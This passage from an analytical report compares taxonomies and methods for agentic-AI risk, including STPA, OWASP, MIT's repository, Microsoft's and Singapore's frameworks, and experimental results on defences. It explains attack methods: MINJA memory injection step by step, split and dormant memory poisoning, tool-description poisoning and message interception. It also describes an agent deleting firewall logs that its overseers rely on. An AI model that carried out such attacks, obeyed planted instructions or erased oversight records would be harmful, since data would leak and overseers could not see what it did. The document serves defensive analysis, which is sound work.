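Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA, which engineers use in aviation, rail and the car industry. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them.

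In the patching agent example, an organisation has given an agent broad write access so that it can install software on company devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The insider does not belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow it to delete the logs, so it does both. The agencies' example ends there, but an analyst could continue it with STPA.

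A loss is any harm or cost that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The company might list an intrusion that it cannot investigate and an intrusion through a flaw it failed to patch. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Missing firewall logs are a hazard. They do no damage unless someone breaks in, but then investigators have no evidence. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint: the logs must remain available for as long as investigators may need them.

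**Control structure.** The analyst next draws a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give and the information they get back. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. Employees send requests to the agent, and the agent sends commands to the devices and the log store. IT administrators set the agent's permissions. The security team monitors the firewall logs and can have the agent suspended. The diagram shows that the security team depends on the logs for feedback, so an agent that can delete them can keep the team from noticing when something goes wrong.

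**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst then takes each command and asks whether it could cause a hazard in any of four ways. For two of the patching agent's commands, the answers might be:

| How the command becomes unsafe | Delete old firewall logs | Install a patch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | The disk fills up and the firewall stops recording | A device keeps a flaw that attackers know about |
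| The agent gives it when it is harmful | Investigators lose records they still need | A faulty patch disables a device |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The deletion happens before the archive has copied the records | Every device gets the patch before anyone has tested it |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | The deletion continues into recent records | The installation ends halfway and leaves a device unusable |

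At this stage the analyst does not consider causes or existing defences. The table already shows that permanently banning log deletion would also cause a problem, because someone has to free disk space.

Finally, the analyst identifies **loss scenarios**, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. The agent might delete records that investigators need because it checks its own permissions instead of the requester's. An honest administrator might write "clean up" and mean "compress". The agent might be unable to detect that an investigation is open. The security team might not notice the deletion because the agent reports only that patching is complete.

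These scenarios need different controls. Checking the requester's authority would stop the insider but not the administrator with the ambiguous request. The guidance recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, which could stop both if the reviewer knows about the investigation. It also recommends running agents without write access to logs. The company would then need another process to remove old records after archiving them.

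A team using OWASP's catalogue would have found much of this. The excessive access is privilege compromise (T3), the deletion is tool misuse (T2), and the missing records make actions untraceable (T8). But the team would have to notice for itself that these three entries concern one action, and that the deletion is safe only after archiving. STPA requires the analyst to ask about timing for every command.

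### What studies of agents have found

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using three tools, which list events, change them and send email. In the main example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. The agent's email to colleagues then reveals the reason for the change, even though there is no attacker and each tool works as it should.

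Doshi and colleagues used a shortened version of the method. They listed the people the agent affects, including those who only receive its emails, and asked what each of them values. A user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Other attendees value prompt notice, so a late message is also a loss. After asking which behaviour could cause each loss, they wrote two requirements and turned them into precise rules:

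- The details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, and so is anything derived from them. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each attendee.

The privacy rule does not depend on a model recognising that a medical appointment is sensitive, whereas screening outgoing mail with a second language model does. The rule about notice covers a failure to act, which is easy to leave out of a list of attacks.

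Software outside the agent would check each tool call against four lists: data flows to block, steps to require, actions to allow without asking, and cases the user must decide. This requires tools to label their data, so Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol to have every tool declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. The software could then block any flow of private data to a tool that writes to the outside world.

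They tested the idea with Alloy, a program that searches a logical model of a system for sequences of steps that break a rule. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. Alloy checked every sequence up to a set length, but in a simplified model rather than a running agent. The checking software had not yet been built, and the protection fails if a tool labels private data as public. The study shows that the rules are consistent and leave the agent useful, but it does not yet show that they would work in a real office.

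The same kind of rule would stop the office assistant from leaking the salary file. The outside address isn't allowed to see the file, so the checking software would block the invitation whether the cause was a planted email, a poisoned memory or the assistant's own mistake. A component catalogue lists those causes as separate entries with separate controls.

STPA can also cover the organisation around the software. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied it and two related methods to a coding agent inside an AI company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They modelled a generic company from public documents and found responsibilities with no named owner, missing feedback, and delays long enough to make otherwise sound controls ineffective. They also found that everyday adjustments could gradually weaken safeguards without any single failure. Real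 companies may have some of the missing owners without naming them in public documents. Still, a threat list organised by component is unlikely to reveal a missing owner, because no component corresponds to one.

### The cost of STPA and the value of component lists

Defenders of component lists can reply that few teams have the skill or time for such an analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that even a small system of five components requires a team to produce and maintain a lot of material. AI adds to the work, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, names opaque systems, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs as particular difficulties. Answering OWASP's six questions takes a team far less work.

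The best evidence on the effort required comes from a Google pilot that Mylius describes. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on a service's reliability and found defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The work was clearly worthwhile for Google, but a small company with one office assistant might have built it in less than five months.

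Language models could do some of the work, as Mylius suggests, but someone would still have to check the results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses them this way and found hazards in the tool itself, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that goes out with unresolved errors.

Results are also hard to reuse. The table for the patching agent would not help the maker of a calendar assistant much, and even the patching team would have to revise it after adding a tool. By contrast, OWASP's entry on memory poisoning applies to any agent with a memory, and separate companies can use its number to refer to the same problem. The general rules an analysis produces are easier to reuse than its table. "Private data must not reach a tool that writes to the outside world" would suit many agents, although each company would still have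 to decide what counts as private.

Different analysts may also reach different results. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists subjectivity and complexity among the method's limits. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. They argue that the method at least records these judgements, so a colleague can challenge them. Component lists also leave room for disagreement, but analysts start from the same list.

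The agencies can consistently recommend both approaches, because "insufficient" means that component analysis is not enough by itself. They recommend OWASP and ATLAS mainly to companies about to deploy an agent. STPA appears in a later chapter on future risks, for security practitioners and researchers who are helping to develop standards. A company can use a catalogue to learn about attacks on other people's systems, which a diagram of its own agent would not show. Because no general catalogue can describe in advance the company's particular combination of tools, permissions and people, it can use STPA to examine that combination.

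The two approaches can also be used together. When an analyst asks why the patching agent might delete the wrong logs, a catalogue helps them remember possible causes such as memory poisoning, a stolen identity or a tampered configuration file. Mylius notes that a team using STPA can begin with the losses that matter most. A small company could go through OWASP's six questions for its whole assistant and use STPA only for the few actions it could not undo, such as deleting records or sending files to an outside address.

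## Sorting by harm

STPA starts from a list of losses, which each team writes for its own system. A harm-centred taxonomy is a ready-made list of losses. The salary leak goes under loss of privacy, whatever caused it.

### The case for starting with the loss

Most people affected by a failure care about what they lost. Staff whose salaries leaked will want to know who has seen the figures, and will care little whether the weakness was in the assistant's tools or its memory. Law and insurance also focus on losses. A privacy regulator asks whose data got out, a court asks what damage the claimant suffered, and an insurer asks whether the policy covers it. The technical cause can affect who is liable, but a claim usually requires a loss.

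People can also identify a loss before they know its cause. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, an April 2025 Microsoft whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes a company whose agents help set annual rewards for staff. Employees who are unhappy with their share sue for discrimination, and the company cannot explain the decisions because it never recorded how the agents reached them. OWASP's catalogue covers the missing records (T8) but has no entry for discrimination.

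A list of losses should also last longer than a list of techniques, as Greshake and colleagues intended theirs to. New tools create new ways to lose money or privacy, but the kinds of loss change slowly.

### From language models to agents

Much of the current work builds on *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). Weidinger and colleagues drew on computer science, linguistics and the social sciences to list harms that language models already caused or might cause. They argued that developers need a broad view of these harms because reducing one can make another worse. For example, a company that stores every conversation to detect abuse also has more private data that could leak.

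A 2022 version of the taxonomy has six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from the way people interact with a model, such as trusting it too much
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

Only the area of malicious uses requires someone who means harm. OWASP's catalogue mostly covers attackers who turn an agent against the company or the users it serves, whereas Weidinger and colleagues were concerned with users and developers who use a model to hurt others, for instance by writing a fraudulent message. A security team could defend its agent perfectly against the attackers OWASP describes and still leave it useful to someone committing fraud.

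These categories came from work on systems that produce text. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Chan and colleagues, examines systems that act more independently. It treats agency narrowly, as a property that machine learning systems can have to varying degrees, and argues that researchers should anticipate the harms early because the economic and military incentives to build such systems are strong. It also maintains that people remain responsible for preventing harm even when a system has some agency. So when a taxonomy records "the AI" as the cause of a loss, investigators should still look for whoever deployed it, set its permissions or ignored the warnings.

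### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest collection organised by harm is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. As updated in March 2026, it covers 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The researchers wanted a common vocabulary because the frameworks use words inconsistently. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model should not leak its training data, or that citizens should be free from government surveillance.

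They built the categories by copying the risks in their original wording, trying to sort them with an existing taxonomy, and revising that taxonomy until the relevant risks fitted. For the classification by harm, they started with Weidinger and colleagues' six areas. The most common risks that did not fit were failures of AI systems themselves, security vulnerabilities, and problems of competition and governance among developers and states. The final classification has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

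| Domain | Subdomains, in short |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment; exposure to toxic content; worse performance for some groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Leaked or inferred private information; vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared view of reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Mass disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
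| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human work; competitive races; governance failure; environmental damage |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; welfare of AI systems; multi-agent risks |

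Several subdomains are conditions that can lead to harm, such as a security vulnerability, an opaque model or a weak regulator, rather than harms. Slattery and colleagues therefore describe the scheme as covering both hazards and harms. The salary leak would fit both subdomains of privacy and security, one for the lost data and the other for the attack. OWASP's headings are similarly mixed. Slattery and colleagues accept that domains overlap, but they filed each risk under whichever category seemed most relevant, so the totals depend on many small choices.

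The second scheme classifies the same risks by cause. It grew out of a 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy of the ways an AI system might become dangerous, and it consists of three questions:

| Question | Share of the risks |
|---|---|
| Whose decision or action causes the risk? | People 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other 30% |
| When does it arise? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

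"Other" includes risks that the original framework described too vaguely to place. For the first question, it also includes risks that arise from people and AI together.

Slattery and colleagues needed two schemes because some of the frameworks they had collected sorted risks by how they arise and others by what they lead to, and neither set of categories could hold the other's entries. Two leaks show why both schemes are useful. The planted email made the office assistant send out salaries, and the calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues analysed told coworkers about a medical appointment. Both leaks belong to the privacy subdomain and happened after deployment, but the email was a person's intentional act and the calendar message was an AI's unintentional one. These are the two most common combinations of causes in the database, with 18% and 14% of the risks. OWASP's catalogue deals mainly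 with the first.

The percentages show how often frameworks describe a kind of risk, which may have little to do with how often it occurs. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements for risks that people cause and technical standards for risks that AI causes. That division looks too simple for cases like the salary leak, which a person caused, because training would not deter whoever sent the email and the most promising defences are technical.

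The database also leaves out how likely or severe each risk is, so users cannot use it to rank the entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, covers some of this separately. It has surveyed experts on which risks they expect to do the most severe harm, and its incident tracker classifies reported events by type of harm, severity and the people affected.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), version 1 of the repository had about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks in August 2024, and three updates have since more than doubled the number of categories. The repository draws on published frameworks, so a new danger is added only after one of them has included it. Multi-agent risks, which take up a whole group in OWASP's catalogue, appear in only 7% of the documents. On average, a framework covers 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains.

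In the paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses the two. Anyone citing a subdomain by number should check which version they have.

The seven domains are now used to index other material. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a website where a reader can choose a subdomain, such as fraud, and see the published risks, reported incidents, and relevant laws and policies together. A regulator could use it to look for harms that occur often but that few rules address. Michaels and colleagues warn against comparing the collections too directly, because each incident is filed under only one domain even if it involved several, and the laws and policies are disproportionately American.

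### The four orderings compared

| | Component or layer | Attack step | Unsafe interaction | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A threat to one part of the system | A technique that serves an attacker's goal | A command in particular circumstances | A loss and the people who bear it |
| Who is protected | Mainly the organisation that runs the agent, and its users | The organisation under attack | Anyone whose losses the analysts decide to include | Users, other people and society |
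| Is an attacker assumed? | Usually | Always | No | No |
| What the user does next | Gives each threat to the team that owns the part | Looks for a step to detect or block | Writes a constraint on the command | Judges how serious the loss is, then looks for causes |
| What a new technology changes | New parts bring new entries, as MCP and A2A did with T16 | New techniques appear under mostly stable tactics | The team redraws its diagram and repeats the analysis | New causes appear under mostly stable headings |

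A list of threats sorted by harm reaches the most people, but it takes the most work to use, because someone still has to trace each loss to the parts of the system that could cause it.

Because the headings are stable, a company does not have to reorganise its risk register whenever a new protocol comes out, but it also gets no prompt to look at the protocol. An attack through a malicious tool server would have fitted under privacy or fraud before MCP existed, so no one would have learned from the headings that MCP had opened a new way in.

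Microsoft and two bodies in Singapore have therefore tried to combine causes and outcomes in one scheme.

### Microsoft's failure modes and effects

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, compiled a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team started with failures it had found itself, had groups across the company vet the list, and then interviewed outside developers.

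The taxonomy divides failures into security and safety. A security failure compromises the agent's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure typically harms users or society, for example by giving some people worse service than others. The taxonomy then splits each category into novel failures, which occur only in agents, and existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

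| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 failure modes, including biased allocation and loss of an organisation's knowledge | 6, including compromised agents and impostors |
| Existing | 7, including invented facts and unhealthy attachment to an agent | 10, including memory poisoning and incorrect permissions |

Bryan and colleagues also define eight effects: misalignment, abuse of the agent's ability to act, denial of service, incorrect decisions, loss of users' trust, impact outside the intended environment, harm to users, and loss of knowledge. The entry on biased allocation shows how they connect the two lists:

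| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | An agent that has to balance people's priorities favours some of them because of a bias in its model |
| Effects | Harm to users, loss of trust, incorrect decisions |
| Where it is likely | In systems that balance competing priorities without explicit rules |
| Example | An agent manages calendars for staff around the world and favours those in the US, so the others get worse working hours |

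The office assistant could easily fail this way when it arranges the Lisbon meeting, even with no attacker involved and every tool working. The entry also gives the developer a good idea of the fix, which is to set explicit rules for whose time takes priority.

Pairing failures with their effects works less well for attacks. Bryan and colleagues list the same six effects, from misalignment to denial of service, for all six novel security failures, so readers can't tell from the list whether an impostor agent does different damage from a compromised one. The repetition is reasonable because an attacker who controls an agent can choose what to do with it, so the damage depends on the agent's powers and the attacker's aims. The effects of a bias or a misplaced priority are more predictable.

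Microsoft has filled in only part of its scheme's second axis, which covers effects. The whitepaper lists no effects for the 17 existing failures, which include memory poisoning. It defines impact outside the intended environment as an effect, which would naturally cover harm to outsiders, but does not assign it to any failure mode.

A case study supplies some of what the memory entry lacks. The team built an email assistant with a long-term memory and sent it one message that told it to forward future correspondence about internal code to an outside address. The assistant then forwarded four of the ten test emails about such code. In the other six cases, it had not consulted its memory before replying. When the team instructed it to check its memory every time, the attack's success rate rose from 40% to more than 80%. The poisoned memory had no noticeable effect on unrelated emails, so a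 user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The team released version 2.0 in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes. Four closely resemble entries in OWASP's lists: supply chain compromise, goal hijacking, abuse of MCP and plugins, and trust escalation between agents. The other three are:

- **Visual attacks:** an agent that operates a screen reads instructions that a person would not notice, such as minute text.
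- **Contaminated sessions:** material planted early in a session biases later steps, although no single step looks suspicious.

- **Disclosure of capabilities:** the agent reveals its tools or approval rules, which helps someone plan an attack.

All seven concern attacks, probably because of how the evidence was gathered. The first version relied largely on interviews and anticipated problems, whereas the second draws on a year of the red team's attempts to break into working systems. That work teaches a team much more about intruders than about, for example, whether staff outside the US get worse meeting times. If the taxonomy keeps growing this way, it will look more like a security catalogue.

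### Singapore's two frameworks

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, combines the axes more thoroughly in its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, require every risk to have three parts:

- **An element of the system:** this can be a component such as memory, a feature of the overall design such as access controls, or a capability such as making payments.
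- **A failure mode:** the agent fails by itself, someone manipulates it from outside, or a tool or resource malfunctions.
- **One or more hazards:** four concern security (data, applications, infrastructure, and identity and access), and five concern safety (illegal activity, discriminatory content, inappropriate content, danger to users, and misrepresentation).

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* is unusual in sorting risks by what an agent can do. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to individual tools because many products do the same job and one product can do several. For example, four search services all give an agent access to the internet, while a single tool server for GitHub lets it read other people's code changes and make its own. The framework separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those that come with a particular capability, so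 a company whose agent cannot make payments can skip the payment risks.

One of the worked examples is a research agent that searches the web and writes reports:

| Step | Entry for the research agent |
|---|---|
| Element | Internet and search access |
| Failure mode | External manipulation |
| Risk | Malicious websites expose the agent to prompt injection |
| Hazards | All |
| Impact and likelihood | 4 out of 5 and 5 out of 5 |
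| Company's thresholds | 3 and 4, so the risk needs controls |
| Controls | Check inputs for attacks, neutralise web content before it enters a prompt, and search through a structured interface instead of copying whole pages |

The agent starts with 38 applicable risks. Scoring reduces them to 10, for which the framework recommends 17 controls. The developer gets a much shorter list than OWASP's six questions would produce for most agents, along with a record of why the company set aside the other 28 risks. But the list depends on the scores, so a company that underestimates a risk also drops the controls for that risk.

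The "All" in the hazards row reflects the same problem that Microsoft had. Once someone manipulates the agent, almost any harm can follow, so the type of harm does little to narrow the choice of controls. The entry for deleted files is more informative. It applies to agents that manage files and data, and it lists data and applications as the assets the company could lose and both the agent's own failure and outside manipulation as possible causes. OWASP would classify the same event as either tool misuse or misaligned behaviour, depending on whether there was an attacker.

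The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives broader guidance to companies that deploy agents. The framework, now in version 1.5, treats an agent's components as sources of risk and lists five harmful outcomes: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. It gives factors that make a bad outcome more severe or more likely and leaves each company to apply them, but it does not match individual components to individual outcomes.

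In rough summary, the entry on data breaches covers those caused by an attack and those caused by the agent's failure to recognise that information is sensitive. The impact is greater if the agent can reach confidential data, keeps it in memory between sessions, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. A breach is more likely if the agent takes in material from outside systems. All of these factors apply to the office assistant, which has salary files, a long-term memory and an inbox open to strangers, and can send invitations. A company could work this out without knowing about attack mechanisms such as the confused deputy.

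IMDA then recommends threat modelling to identify the specific ways an attacker could cause the outcome, and refers readers to OWASP's threat catalogue.

### What an engineer can do with a harm category

Security specialists who prefer component lists can object that an engineer cannot work out from a harm category what to change. A company that wants to prevent loss of privacy might narrow a permission, filter outgoing mail or retrain a model, and the category offers no basis for choosing among them. Khoo and colleagues make a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework, which they consider clear about principles but lacking in specific technical measures. Their complaint about OWASP's catalogue and MAESTRO is that developers without security training struggle to use them.

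MIT's own tools partly support the objection. When the Navigator came out in April 2026, readers could use it to find the incidents and laws related to a harm, but Michaels was still exploring a systematic way to link harms to mitigations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the Navigator now connects mitigations too. However, the Initiative's classification of mitigations is still a draft, and the Initiative advises keeping the list separate from evidence that they work.

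Knowing the harm helps an engineer decide how strict a control should be. The same calendar tool can move a team meeting or send salaries to a stranger, and only the second justifies interrupting someone for approval. Microsoft's 2026 update recommends approval rules that become stricter as an action gets harder to reverse and affects more of the system. IMDA describes a similar approach at the software company Dayos, which has an agent that handles requests to its IT department. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

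| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |

The remaining 10%, such as changes to security settings, are severe and hard to reverse.

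Dayos's first tier also shows why a company should not rely on harm alone. A mistaken password reset is easy to correct, but an attacker who persuades the agent to reset someone else's password can use the account immediately, so an audit two weeks later would come too late. A team that also read OWASP's entry on impersonation (T9) would have reason to treat those requests more carefully.

A loss can serve as the control if the team describes it precisely enough. Software can check whether "salary data reaches someone outside payroll," a condition like Doshi and colleagues' privacy rule for the calendar agent, but "loss of privacy" is too broad to put into code. The engineers' objection is therefore strongest against broad headings like the MIT repository's "power centralization," which nobody could turn into a check on a calendar tool.

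Some harms call for changes outside the software. In one of Bryan and colleagues' scenarios, a company hands its financial records to an agent and then loses access when the supplier goes out of business, and none of the staff remember how to produce the accounts. An engineer might back up the records, but only a manager can make sure staff keep practising the work. IMDA accordingly advises companies to maintain their employees' basic skills.

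## Does the attacked component show where to put the defence?

An engineer who reads "loss of privacy" still has to find the part to change. Classifying threats by component is meant to identify that part in advance. A threat filed under memory goes to the people who run the memory, and a check placed there should stop it. Chu makes the strongest version of this claim and supports it with the theorem that a control on one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Experiments are a better test of the claim, and several groups of researchers have attacked one part of an agent and measured how well defences fitted to that part worked.

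### Attacks on memory

Many agents store past requests along with the reasoning they used, and retrieve the most similar records as worked examples when a new request comes in. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, attacked this kind of memory with a method called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries. In the medical example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the data of patient B, so that A might get B's prescription. The attack has three elements:

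- **A bridging step:** a sentence that connects the two patients, such as a claim that A's data is now saved under B.
- **An indication prompt:** extra text, added to a normal question about A, that leads the agent to write the bridging step into its own reasoning. The agent then stores that reasoning.
- **Progressive shortening:** the attacker repeats the process with less extra text each time, until the question looks normal but the stored reasoning still leads to B.

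The shortening matters because the agent retrieves records by similarity. A normal-looking question is more likely to resurface when a doctor asks about A.

Dong and colleagues tried MINJA on a shopping agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent with two hospital databases. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the malicious reasoning, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim followed it. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% for the shopping agent running GPT-4o.

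Screening the incoming queries worked poorly. A detection prompt written for the medical attack caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one hospital database but none on the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 123 of the 135 medical queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones.

What the memory already held made a larger difference. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the medical attack with an empty memory and then with six legitimate records in it, two of them about the victim. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with a small Llama model, but they tested only one pair of patients. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, a fuller memory protected some agents much more than others. When they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, success fell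 from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital database but stayed above 80% on the other and on the shopping agent.

MINJA also needs all users to share one memory. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking an account, but that is much harder than typing questions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that most memory attacks assume access to the memory or the agent, which an outsider would not have. In a company where everyone uses the same agent, any employee has that access. For a personal assistant, the more realistic route for an attack is content that the agent picks up through its tools.

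Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, included that route. They wrote 1,227 test cases in which poison reaches the memory through a user, a tool's result or another agent, and ran them on ten models. The cases have three levels of difficulty:

- **Direct:** one false entry, such as a note that the company's software has moved to an address the attacker owns.
- **Split:** several notes that each look harmless but together lead to that address.
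- **Dormant:** a rule that matters in only one situation, such as copying in an outside address on the month-end financial report.

The table gives the percentage of responses that did what the attacker wanted. The last column is the agent's accuracy when nobody had poisoned its memory.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
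| Check each entry for consistency before storing it | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| Favour reliable sources when retrieving | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| General prompt injection detector | 12.6 | 30.4 | 35.1 | 93.3 |
| Three memory defences combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that checks made when the agent writes to memory can miss attacks, because a split or dormant entry looks harmless when it is stored. But the consistency check still prevented almost two-thirds of the dormant attacks that had succeeded without it, and the combined defences reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the attacked component shows where to put the defence, although a team defending memory still has to choose between acting when the agent writes an entry and acting when it reads one.

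*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, that ran the same language model. Attackers got their content stored in 34% of attempts on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Stored content then influenced a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of roughly 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when it decides to search. Because the model was the same, the design of the memory probably explains most of the gap. OpenClaw's design is safer, but it gives up some of the help that freer use of memory provides on long tasks.

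### Attacks on tools and on messages

Tool poisoning hides instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads before using the tool. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for this attack, classes it as a special form of indirect prompt injection. When *MCPTox* moved attack texts meant for a tool's results into descriptions, the success rate dropped sharply. A company that tested its agent against poisoned results would therefore learn little about poisoned descriptions. This favours a catalogue that treats each part of a tool separately.

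The largest test so far, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (November 2026), weakens the case for looking only at the tool. It combined 12 agent frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, using tools that actually ran. The attack succeeded in 22.9% of tests. In most of these successes, the agent called the attacker's tool but no loss was confirmed. A secret was confirmed to have reached the attacker in 12.1% of the successes, or a little under 3% of all tests.

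None of the twelve frameworks had an intentional defence against tool poisoning, but the attack's success rate ranged from 0.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. The company could therefore greatly reduce its exposure by choosing a different model, although an engineer guided by the label "tool poisoning" would look to the tool connection, where a defence is clearly missing. The study doesn't show how much protection a defence at the connection would add, because no framework had one to measure.

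Even engineers who start with the tools can put a defence at several points. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) lists defences that verify an action before the agent commits to it, inspect calls and responses as they pass, or roll back an abnormal action afterwards.

Attacks on messages between agents fit the component ordering more neatly. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) introduces the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, in which the attacker intercepts and changes messages to or from one agent without altering the agents. *To trust or not to trust* (2025), which proposes a way for agents to decide which messages to rely on, tests a version that makes the whole system refuse to do its work. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) describes tampering spread over several rounds and notes that these channels often lack strict checks on who sent a message and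 whether anyone has altered it. Such checks belong in the channel and would expose an interceptor, but they would not help if someone had already deceived the sending agent.

Research on these defences is also uneven. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers, of which 66% deal with what an agent takes in and only 4.7% with its actions, such as tool misuse. Attack papers outnumber defence papers by 3.9 to 1. The controls a component catalogue recommends for tools have therefore been tested less than their place in the catalogue might suggest.

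### One cause behind many entries

OWASP's threat model of an enterprise copilot gives at least one example for each threat. These are the first seven, in OWASP's order:

| Threat | What goes wrong | How the example begins |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | The copilot leaks data in every later session | Indirect prompt injection |
| T2 Tool misuse | The calendar sends private data to the attacker | Indirect prompt injection |
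| T3 Privilege compromise | A document search opens restricted files | Misconfiguration |
| T6 Goal manipulation | The copilot searches for sensitive data instead of doing its task | Indirect prompt injection |
| T9 Impersonation | The copilot corrupts customer records in the user's name | Indirect prompt injection |
| T15 Human manipulation | The user pays money into the attacker's account | Indirect prompt injection |
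| T8 Untraceability | Nobody can reconstruct what the copilot did | Indirect prompt injection |

Six of the seven start the same way, as do the examples for code execution (T11) and deceptive behaviour (T7), making eight of the model's eleven threats. If a manager assigned each threat to a different team, most teams would be defending against the same email, and no team would be responsible for the copilot's tendency to follow the email's instructions.

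The count depends on OWASP's choice of examples. Elsewhere in the catalogue, T9 includes the theft of an access token, which needs no injection. Missing logs are also a weakness in their own right, which the planted email exploits but does not cause. The copilot model shows that one cause can lead to many threats, but not how often each threat arises from it.

The shared cause is the language model's failure to separate data from instructions, which David C contrasted with the solution to SQL injection. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and counts it as one of six basic mechanisms behind threats to agents. It is the main mechanism for two of the survey's 17 families of threat (indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking) and contributes to two more (tool failures and the spread of malicious information between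 agents). In the survey, then, the cause is important but far from universal. But the families include many faults that involve no attacker, so it would account for a larger share of a list confined to attacks.

A defence against the shared cause ought to help every component at once. The simplest kind is a detector that looks for planted instructions in whatever the agent reads. Dash and colleagues ran four of them on their memory attacks:

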